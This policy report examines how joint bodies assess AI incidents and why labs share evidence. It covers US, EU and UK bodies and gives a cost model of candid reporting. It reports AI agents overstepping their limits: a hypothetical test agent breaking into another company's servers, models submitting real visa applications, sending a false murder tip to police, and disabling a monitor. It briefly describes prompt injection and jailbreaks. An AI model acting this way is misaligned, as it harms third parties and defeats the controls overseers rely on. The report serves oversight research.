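# Joint bodies that assess AI incidents: how they reach judgements and when decision-makers act on them

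## What is a joint assessment body, and what would it mean for one to be effective?

A joint assessment body, whether standing or temporary, combines information held by several organisations and issues a judgement in its own name. Governments have long used such bodies to judge military threats. They are new in AI, where the argument for them is that evidence about an incident is spread across many organisations.

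Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, also called a lab) is testing an AI agent, meaning a model that has tools and can act without step-by-step direction. The test is a hacking exercise on a network that everyone wrongly believes to be sealed, and over a weekend the agent breaks into the servers of an unrelated software company. The developer has the agent's transcript and the model. The victim has the logs of its cloud accounts and login systems. The outside evaluator that set up the exercise knows how the network was wired and what the agent's instructions said about it. One government agency has the victim's breach report, and a second has intelligence on whether a foreign service was active on the same servers.

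This case is invented, but several incidents of 2026 were similar, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, one of the labs, blamed its own incidents mainly on operational failures. Its test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga. Someone reading only the transcript of such a run might conclude that the agent took the victim for part of the exercise, while someone reading only the victim's logs would see a break-in.

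An assessment is a reasoned judgement about what happened, why, or what is likely. It draws on reports but is distinct from them. It is meant to inform a decision-maker, meaning the official, legislator or company leader who has to choose what to do next.

The developer's first notice to an agency is a raw report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a one-way notification that follows a qualifying event, and warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. That analysis happens during the assessment. An assessment differs from a criminal inquiry, which must establish whether an identifiable person broke the law, an awkward question when nobody instructed the agent. It also differs from an audit, which compares a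 lab's practice with a standard fixed beforehand, so a lab can pass its audit and still have an incident because the standard was poor. An assessment as such binds nobody, unlike a regulator's ruling, which binds the company that receives it.

These activities also interfere with each other. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will not volunteer the facts. This has led to interest in a safe harbour, a legal promise that information reported in good faith will not be used against the reporter, or will be used only in limited ways.

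### Three older models

AI bodies have a short record, so most of the evidence about joint assessment comes from other fields. Intelligence assessment committees combine what several agencies know about a threat and give political leaders a common judgement. An early American one, the Watch Committee, met weekly for most of the 25 years after the North Korean attack of 1950, according to *Warning Intelligence* (1987) by Grabo, who served on its staff. Accident investigation boards, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstruct a crash, determine its probable cause and issue recommendations that others may accept or refuse. Information-sharing organisations let competing companies warn each other about common dangers, usually without issuing a judgement of their own. The Frontier Model Forum does this for six large AI companies under an agreement of March 2025.

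None of these models fully fits an AI body. An intelligence committee works largely from secrets that its member agencies collected without asking the target, whereas an AI body would depend on labs for evidence about their own conduct. The closest intelligence parallel is probably the European Union's Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that it has no collection powers and relies on what member states choose to send. Accident boards have a method worth copying, which is to reconstruct events independently from recorded data. But an aircraft type stays in service for decades, while an AI agent may be obsolete within months and may not behave the same way twice. Information-sharing organisations face the same problem of trust between competitors that an AI body would, but they offer little evidence about how to reach a common verdict because they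 seldom try to.

### What counts as an incident

Here, an AI incident means an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaches the limits set for it. There is no official consensus on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether near-harm counts. The OECD and EU AI Act definitions cover only realised harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near-harm. Most categories in California's SB 53 require injury or catastrophic harm, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

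These definitions affect which events reach an assessor. If the agent in the opening example read some files and left, the event could fall outside both the European and the Californian definitions, unless the files were sensitive enough for fundamental-rights law to apply or the agent had deceived its developer in the process. It would still be the sort of event a joint body should examine.

US agencies have since defined a narrower term, "control incident", that fits the example better. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance published in October by the US standards institute (NIST), signals-intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cyber security agency (CISA), calls it an "SI control incident". It is an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security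 measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. SI stands for "super intelligence", which US official documents now use instead of "AI", following an executive order of 29 September. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the new term takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, so it covers ordinary systems as well as advanced ones.

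In a control incident, an AI system is the source, whereas in a cyber security incident, a system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as in the opening example, where the developer had a control incident and the victim had a cyber security incident. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery it was supposed to leave alone causes a control incident without any break-in.

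The distinction changes what investigators need. A responder at the victim company needs to know how the intruder got in and how to shut it out. Whoever investigates the control incident has to explain why the agent went there. For that, the agencies ask labs to preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints, reasoning traces and even rejected tool calls, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The victim company has very little of this material.

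The agencies do not count an agent's actions as "uninstructed" if an outsider hijacked it by planting text on a web page (a prompt injection), so they do not treat such an event as primarily a control incident. The TechRadar piece objects that this leaves a blind spot for potential victims. That seems right about the victim's losses, but the agencies have a reasonable motive for separating the two cases, since a hijacked agent and one that misbehaves on its own need different repairs. The bigger practical problem is that nobody can apply the definition on the first day. Deciding whether an adversary was behind the agent's behaviour may require combining the developer's transcript, the victim's logs and an intelligence agency's files, so the label is sometimes a result of the joint assessment.

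### From information to reduced harm

For a joint body to be useful, organisations must supply information, the body must form a judgement, the judgement must reach someone with the power to act, that person must decide what to do, and less harm must result. Each step has its own measure, except the decision, which has two.

| Link | Measure | What one would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Information supplied | Coverage | What share of relevant incidents, and of the evidence on each, reaches the body? |
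| Judgement | Accuracy | Does later evidence bear the judgement out? |
| Delivery | Timeliness | Does it arrive while the decision-maker can still act on it? |
| Decision | Uptake | Do decision-makers read, cite, accept or carry out what it says? |
| Decision | Influence | Did a decision change that would otherwise have stayed the same? |
| Reduced harm | Outcome | Are later incidents fewer or less severe than they would have been? |

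If each of the five links held 80% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A body could therefore do each step fairly well and still usually fail to prevent harm. In practice, the links do not fail independently. Ikani divides the success of a warning into analytical, process and political parts, and points out that they trade off against each other. Faster delivery leaves less time for analysis, and analysts who want a busy minister's attention may simplify their findings to the point of losing accuracy.

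Measuring coverage requires an estimate of the total number of incidents, which aviation sometimes has. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. At least ten other channels supplemented the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports. Nobody knows the total for AI control incidents. The TechRadar piece counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four labs between July and October 2026, and its author's own tally exceeds 80. Neither figure deserves much weight, but the gap between them gives some idea of the uncertainty. A body also cannot assume that the labs' automatic monitors catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

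A judgement should contain both a probability and a confidence level, and separating them makes accuracy easier to discuss. A body might think it 70% likely that a network misconfiguration was the main cause of an incident. The confidence level states how good the evidence is, and a body may hold a 70% view on thin evidence. A dissent records a member's disagreement with the common judgement, so that a later reader can check who was right. The probabilities can be tested over many judgements, since about seven in ten of the claims put at 70% should turn out true. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that intelligence agencies could score their estimates this way without major changes to how they work, but stresses that accuracy is only one component of an estimate's quality. An AI body would need years of cases before such scores meant much.

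A timely assessment depends on prompt reporting, because the work cannot start until someone reports the incident. According to the TechRadar piece, OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened. The assessment must also be finished while a warning can still help. Ikani writes that effective military action may already have been out of reach by the time the last messages about a Japanese attack arrived at Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941.

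Decision-makers may not act on an assessment even when the analysis is good. Grabo's rule for warning was that the recipient "must know that he has been warned" and must trust the people warning him enough to act. US intelligence forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in considerable detail. The Biden administration accepted the forecast, but the French and German governments were unconvinced, partly because they remembered the American claims about Iraqi weapons. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

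Decision-makers may also accept an assessment without acting on it. In The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer describes a gap between analysts, who are responsible only for the warning, and policymakers, who are responsible for the decision. Nobody is responsible for getting from one to the other. The officer reports the same gap in large companies, so it could also arise in a lab where safety staff receive the assessment but other managers control the test servers. Uptake can also be high for a bad reason. Politicisation means bending an assessment, or its public use, to suit a policy already chosen, and a politicised assessment may be the most cited of all.

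### Why influence is hard to measure

An assessment influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the assessment. Ikani's scheme mostly avoids this problem, because full success in it requires only that decision-makers receive a warning in time, understand it and consider acting, which this report calls uptake. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who study warnings of violent conflict, similarly distinguish warnings that policymakers notice, accept or act upon, but policymakers who act upon a warning might have acted anyway.

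It is hard to tell whether a joint assessment led to a decision, because decisions have many causes. When the lab in the opening example finally seals its test network, its leaders may have read the joint assessment, but they have also heard from the victim's lawyers, their insurer, several journalists and their own engineers, who perhaps wanted the change all along. Asking the leaders afterwards doesn't settle which of these mattered, since they have reasons to credit whichever cause makes them look best.

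A successful warning also leaves little evidence that it worked. "A non-event attracts no attention," as Grabo put it, and one can rarely prove that a forecast averted a disaster. Analysts quoted by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, argue that accuracy is unmeasurable too, because when a forecast event fails to occur, the forecast may have been wrong, or someone may have acted on it and prevented the event. A warning that works can also look like a false alarm, and KCSI's *Born to Warn* suggests that the resulting damage to their reputation may make intelligence services more conservative the next time.

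This objection is strong against forecasts but much weaker against diagnoses. If a joint body concludes that an agent escaped through a particular misconfigured gateway, later policy cannot change whether that is true, and investigators can replay the agent's recorded actions against the repaired controls to see whether the repair would have stopped it. An AI body that mainly explains past incidents can therefore show that it was right more easily than an intelligence committee can, but it is still just as hard to show that its correct judgements changed anything.

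Much of the record is also secret. Intelligence successes often stay classified, as Ikani notes, so the published cases are heavily skewed towards failures. AI companies also have reasons to keep their records private. The National Law Review article advises companies to conduct incident investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to preserve legal protections. That is sensible advice for the company, but outsiders may never see the documents most likely to show why a lab changed course.

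Uptake can be a misleading measure of a body's influence. Suppose a joint body examines the weekend break-in and makes five recommendations, the main one being to cut all internet access from test machines. The lab's chief executive reads the report, praises it in public and accepts all five, and the lab carries them out within a month. The body's acceptance rate is 100%. But the lab's engineers had drafted the same five changes on the Monday after the incident, and the chief executive had approved them before the body first met. The lab would have made the same decisions without the assessment, so the assessment had no influence on the lab.

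The reverse can also happen. A chief executive might dismiss a report in public and quietly cancel a risky test because of it. A partial remedy is to have decision-makers write down what they intend to do before they see the assessment, then compare that with what they do afterwards. This would have shown that the 100% above was meaningless. It would also create a document that plaintiffs could use in a lawsuit, so a lab would probably want a legal safe harbour before agreeing to it.

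## Which bodies assess AI incidents today, and what can they do?

As of early December 2026, most organisations that deal with AI incidents collect reports, test models or enforce the law. Few issue joint judgements. The clearest examples of joint judgements are statements that US agencies issued together, none of which concerned an AI agent that had escaped its limits.

### The Super Intelligence Force

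President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after AI company leaders signed a voluntary accord with him on safety controls. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force and shares its leadership with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary responsible for technology. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*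 (2026).

With members this senior, the Force should find it easy to deliver a warning, since many of the people who need to hear it are already members. But the same membership makes politicisation harder to avoid. The Force advises the president on AI policy, and any incident it judges will bear on that policy.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. The charter came with a 120-day period, which news accounts describe in three different ways. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes it as time to settle how the government should handle the technology. MeriTalk describes it as a deadline for recommendations to the president. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* says the White House established the group itself for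 120 days. Counted from the charter, the period ends on 12 February 2027. If CNA is right and the president does not renew the Force, it will expire at about the time it makes its recommendations, and someone else will have to run whatever reporting system it has built.

Michael, who leads a committee on reporting and response, is responsible for building that system. Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. The White House has asked Michael for ways labs can give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a user's trick for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.) A break-in by an agent would fit this list, but a control incident without a break-in, such as unauthorised payments, would have to come under "other issues".

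It isn't settled whether labs will have to use the system. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Clayton explained why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to assist the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. The instruction was sensible, but it was not an assessment, which would have to explain why the agents applied for visas at all.

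The Force has also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, would lead the study. The council's initial members included Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to a short Particle.news summary, *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI*. Both men signed the September accord, so the council may be assessing controls that its own members promised. They know the subject well, but their criticism would carry much more weight than their reassurance because it would run against their interests.

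On 3 December, 49 days after the charter, members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX (the parent company of the lab xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that models do not access digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board should have met by then to review compliance. The companies only "aim" to meet the January date.

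None of these milestones concerns incident reports. An external auditor may come across incidents, but it works for the company that hired it, and the milestones do not require it to tell the government about them. The accord also remains voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), although Trump has called it "morally binding".

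### Where a developer sends its report

Until Michael's system exists, the main guidance for labs is the ten voluntary practices that three agencies published in October. Each agency has a different role. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST. It writes guidance and tests models, but has no enforcement powers. The Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) is part of the NSA, which can draw on foreign intelligence and focuses especially on classified networks and defence contractors. CISA handles cyber security for civilian government and critical infrastructure, and receives legally required cyber incident reports.

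The agencies ask a lab to inform the affected parties, including organisations whose systems the agent only passed through to reach its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. The lab should also make all legally required reports, including those on cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement. After that, according to National Law Review, the agencies would like the lab to send CAISSI and SISC a further, voluntary report on incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why.

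A developer whose agent broke into a software company over a weekend would warn the victim on Monday and send it the relevant parts of the transcript. The developer would then file any reports the law requires with CISA and the FBI, and could also write to CAISSI and SISC to explain what the agent was trying to do. If the agent had found the hole in the network without breaking in, there would be no victim to warn and probably no compulsory report. The government would learn of the near miss only if the developer volunteered it.

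The law therefore gives agencies the strongest right to the evidence that matters least in a control incident. A compulsory cyber report describes how an intruder got in, but the two centres that receive explanations of an agent's behaviour cannot require them. This may change without a new law, since National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become the standard for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A lab that ignored them might then have trouble with a court or an insurer.

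The scope of these reports is also not entirely clear. Under the guidance, a control incident need not affect anyone outside the lab. But a press release of 20 October by NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Taken literally, this excludes an agent that disabled its own monitor inside the lab and includes an agent that an outsider had hijacked, which the guidance excludes. The guidance should prevail, but a company's reporting staff may well read the press release, which is shorter.

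The practices are for companies and do not specify how the three agencies will combine the reports they receive. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists incident information sharing as future work, along with the division of responsibilities among the companies that develop, deploy and use the models.

### Candid reports and prosecutors

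The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force with a memorandum of 13 October, which it made public on 5 November. The Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General co-chair it, and its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Its tasks, as National Law Review lists them, are to

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI
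- prevent its offices from getting in the way of each other's cases
- recommend enforcement priorities
- act as the main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force
- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate civil lawsuits that the department brings
- develop guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on legislation.

A lab that confides in the Force may reasonably worry that enforcers will learn what it discloses. The FTC's chairman helps to lead the Force, and the Justice Department has a formal link to it. Clayton has said that any AI wrongdoing would go to one of those two agencies for enforcement. If a lab's engineers found that they had known about the faulty network connection since June, both an assessor and a prosecutor would want to know.

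Clayton wants government both to police industry and to talk openly with it. In an interview on 17 October, he said that the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat" and called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and industry. The Force's leaders had already warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, inadequate corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility".

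Labs arguably have little to fear from prosecutors. The memorandum is mainly about foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, and a lab whose agent acted unexpectedly does not obviously fit any of these groups. Criminal charges also usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, which is difficult when nobody told the agent to act. The FTC is probably a more realistic concern, because it can bring a civil case over unfair or deceptive conduct without proving intent. A lab that had advertised its tests as secure would be at risk of such a case.

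The threat of punishment for not reporting gives a company a reason to report an incident promptly, but it does much less to make the company explain the incident fully. An agency can eventually discover that a lab failed to report a break-in, but it may never discover that the lab left an embarrassing paragraph out of its analysis. Threats are therefore likely to produce prompt reports that contain little information. Wei and Heim found the same conflict in older industries.

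The memorandum also says the department's offices should notify the task force, when it asks, as they seek to open AI investigations and before they bring charges. National Law Review notes that this may slow investigations and gives company lawyers another place to make their case. Early notice might also give the task force a chance to finish an assessment before charges make everyone involved stop talking, though none of its six tasks provides for that.

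### What a joint judgement looks like in practice

The best recent example of a joint judgement concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement after US AI companies privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies assessed the situation with those companies and concluded that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

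In this case, several agencies received information from several labs, reached a common judgement and published it. That is most of what a joint assessment body is supposed to do, although this was not an AI incident.

The judgement is rather hard to use because the agencies did not identify the affected systems. Their wording also does not separate how soon the problem will arise from how widely it will spread. It could describe either a weakness that attackers could exploit today against a few systems or one that will affect almost everybody in five years.

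On the same day, the NSA told owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. This is compatible with the rest of the government's position, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presents it as a disagreement. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), so a military secret that has to last for decades needs better protection now, even if no attack is imminent. Still, an assessment that leaves readers to work this out for themselves is not a very good one.

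NIST was not among the signatories, although it owns the civilian cryptography standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's own statement appeared late the next day, named no algorithms and was not linked from its home page. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy. Some of this secrecy is justified, because naming a weak algorithm before its users can replace it would help attackers. But outsiders cannot check whether the judgement is right.

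*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publicly supported the move to the new standards. Their support is evidence of uptake but provides little evidence of accuracy, especially if some of the eight supplied the discoveries.

The NSA, FBI and CISA had issued an earlier joint advisory on 8 September, which accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against US labs (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The labs were the victims in that case and made the discovery in the December case, so neither shows whether the agencies would jointly publish a finding that a US lab was at fault.

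### Europe, Britain and the links between governments

Public bodies elsewhere have either more legal power than CAISSI or more experience of working together, though seldom on incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) surveyed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey relied on public information up to 31 August, so it would have missed confidential arrangements and the US guidance of October.

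The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. The office can require documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for reasons that include giving an incomplete or misleading answer. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

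These powers only partly suit control incidents. Companies do not have to report near misses, because the Act counts only incidents that caused harm. The Act also mainly covers models on the EU market, so it is less clear that the office could obtain test records for a model that a company never released. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which is probably the nearest European equivalent of a joint judgement. The alert can prompt an evaluation but is not binding.

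The UK AI Security Institute has no such powers. It is a government research body that tests advanced models, often before release, with the labs' agreement. This work gives it skills that an incident investigator would need, such as rerunning a model to see whether a behaviour recurs. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings together. They were measuring the models' capabilities, not investigating an incident.

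The same is true of the international network of such institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the EU. The members have run joint testing exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025, and compared how differences in method changed the results. They have exchanged test designs, scores and practical lessons, which are useful preparation for a joint investigation but much easier to share than a lab's confidential logs.

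Axios reported in September 2026 that the US and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and the US also announced a channel for AI incidents between the two countries. Neither government is publicly known to have sent the other an incident report through it. Even if the channel works well, it would mostly carry warnings, since each side would be reluctant to share the evidence needed to check them.

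### The bodies compared

Congress may soon have its own body for assessing AI incidents. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as a planned rapid-response body for AI failures. Its members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to assess what caused an incident and inform Congress's response. The caucus aims to assess incidents jointly, but it is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and her party takes control of both chambers in January. The SAFE outline from three House members and a proposed National Cyber and AI Investigations Board are at earlier stages.

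| Body | Members | Source of information | Power to compel | Product | Recipient | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Senior US officials | Labs and agencies | Only through the FTC or Justice Department | Recommendations, reporting system | President | Accounts of meetings |
| President's science advisers | Sacks, Kratsios, technology leaders | Not specified | None | Risk report | The Force | Announcement of the study |
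| CAISSI | One NIST centre | Voluntary reports, model tests | None | Guidance, evaluations | Developers, government | Guidance |
| SISC | One NSA centre | Voluntary reports, NSA expertise | None over labs | Guidance | Developers, network defenders | Guidance |
| CISA | One agency | Required and voluntary cyber reports | Limited to cyber reporting law | Advisories | Network defenders | Guidance, advisories |
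| Authors of the December statement | ONCD, NSA, CISA | Labs' disclosures | None over the disclosures | Joint judgement on cryptography | Public, infrastructure owners | Conclusion without technical details |
| Authors of the September advisory | NSA, FBI, CISA | Not specified | FBI's investigative powers | Joint warning on distillation | AI companies, public | Advisory |
| Justice Department task force | Department offices, including the FBI | Investigations | Subpoenas and charges, through its members | Coordination, enforcement guidance | Prosecutors | Founding memorandum |
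| House AI caucus | Members of both parties | Members' contacts | None | Planned assessments | Congress | Announcement of its launch |
| EU AI Office | Commission staff | Required reports, information demands | Yes, with fines | Compliance decisions | Providers, Commission | Guidance, code of practice |
| UK AI Security Institute | One government body | Model access by agreement | None | Evaluations | Government, labs, public | Evaluations |
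| International institute network | Nine countries and the EU at launch | Members' tests | None | Joint tests | Members, public | Test reports |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Each other's notices | None | Warnings | The other government | Announcement of the channel |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | Member companies | None in law | Shared warnings, advice on practice | Members | Papers on practice |

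So far, the role of CAISSI, SISC and CISA in control incidents is to collect reports, and Michael's system would also collect them. The Frontier Model Forum and the US–China channel pass information between their members. The UK institute publishes evaluations and the international network publishes joint ones, but these cover what models do in tests. Only the two groups of US agencies have issued joint judgements about a threat, though the caucus intends to and the Force could.

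The EU AI Office and the Justice Department have the strongest powers to demand evidence. Each acts for a single institution and must decide whether a company broke the rules. The agencies that issued the December statement reached a common view, but they relied on what the labs chose to disclose.

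## Why would developers and agencies share what they know?

A joint assessment body without legal powers will depend on what labs choose to tell it, as the agencies behind the December statement did. Legal powers only partly solve this problem, because officials have to know that an incident happened before they can demand the records. How many incidents a body learns about therefore depends largely on whether the people who know about them have good reason to report them.

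### What holds information back

Liability is the most obvious obstacle for a developer. In the weekend break-in at the software company, suppose that one of the lab's engineers had noticed the open network connection in June. A candid report would say so, and the victim's lawyers could use it, because negligence claims depend on what the defendant knew or should have known. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but it makes candour riskier for developers.

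Reputation matters most when a company needs investors. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the visa applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A company about to sell shares has more to lose from bad news, but also from hiding it, since investors can sue over a prospectus that omits a material risk.

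Competition also discourages labs from sharing, though less obviously. An incident report may reveal which tools a lab gives its agents, how it trains them and what an unreleased model can do. Competitors benefit from reading the report whether or not they file any themselves, so each lab would prefer to read others' reports without filing its own.

Companies also cite antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as a reason not to share. The risk seems narrower than they sometimes suggest. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a warning about a misconfigured gateway seems similar. An agreement among labs to delay their next models until everyone had fixed the gateway would be riskier, because it would restrict what customers can buy.

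Government agencies face other obstacles. Classification limits a secret to people with the right clearance, which most lab engineers lack. Under another rule, originator control, the agency that supplied a secret decides who else may see it. If the NSA knows from an allied service that foreign spies were active on the software company's servers, a joint body may need the NSA's consent, and perhaps the ally's, before it can tell the lab. The body could then conclude that an outsider hijacked the agent but be unable to explain its reasons. Agencies partly solve this by writing a second version of the intelligence that leaves out how they got it.

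The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks on the United States, found a serious failure to share information. In early 2000, the CIA learned that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Neither name reached the US watchlist until August 2001. Carelessness was part of the reason, but the Commission also observed that officials risked criminal, civil and administrative sanctions for sharing too much and received few rewards for sharing.

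### A simple reporting decision

Suppose a firm loses 10 units through lawsuits and embarrassment if it reports an incident candidly, and 40 if it stays silent and is found out. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the expected loss from silence is 40*p*, so the firm does better by reporting only when *p* is above 25%. A safe harbour that cuts the loss from reporting to 4 lowers this threshold to 10% (4/40).

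A government could reach the same 10% by raising the cost of discovered silence from 40 to 100. On these figures, protection and punishment look interchangeable. They stop being interchangeable once the firm can file a bare notice, which admits the break-in and leaves out what the engineer saw in June. Say that the bare notice costs 5, and that there is a 10% chance of someone later finding the omission, which would cost another 30. Its expected cost is 5 + 3 = 8. If the chance of anyone discovering the break-in itself is 50%, the firm faces these expected costs:

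| Policy | Silence | Bare notice | Candid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Discovered silence costs 100 | 50 | 8 | 10 |
| Safe harbour for candid reports only | 20 | 8 | 4 |

The firm files the bare notice in the first two cases and the candid report only in the third. Heavier penalties for omissions could also encourage candour. If a discovered omission cost 60 instead of 30, the bare notice would cost 11 and the firm would narrowly prefer the candid report. But this works only if somebody can find omissions, which requires the lab to have kept its records.

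The numbers are invented, and the model is simplified. It assumes that the firm knows it has had an incident, and it leaves out any benefits of reporting, such as help from an agency or a reputation for honesty. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, so it either thought discovery fairly likely or valued something that the model omits. The model also treats a company as one person, when the engineer, the lawyer and the chief executive face different risks and each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely. Finally, it omits the possibility that a generous safe harbour might make a lab less careful in the first place.

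The chance of discovery also varies widely between incidents. Some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. For a near miss that stayed inside the lab, the chance may be 2%. The lab's expected loss from staying silent is then 0.8, compared with 4 from a protected report, so silence is still the better choice for the lab. A safe harbour of this kind would therefore do little to encourage reports of near misses unless the loss from reporting fell almost to zero or reporting gave the lab something it wanted.

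### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer describes. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

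In another incident, one of Anthropic's models sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. News accounts differ on how Anthropic handled it. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, says the company hid the tip for more than two months before telling the police. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report that draws on Axios, says Anthropic detected the visa and police incidents in late September and then reported them. The two accounts could both be right about the dates if Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time, in which case "hid" is the wrong word. An investigator would still want to check the detection date against the company's own alerts and messages.

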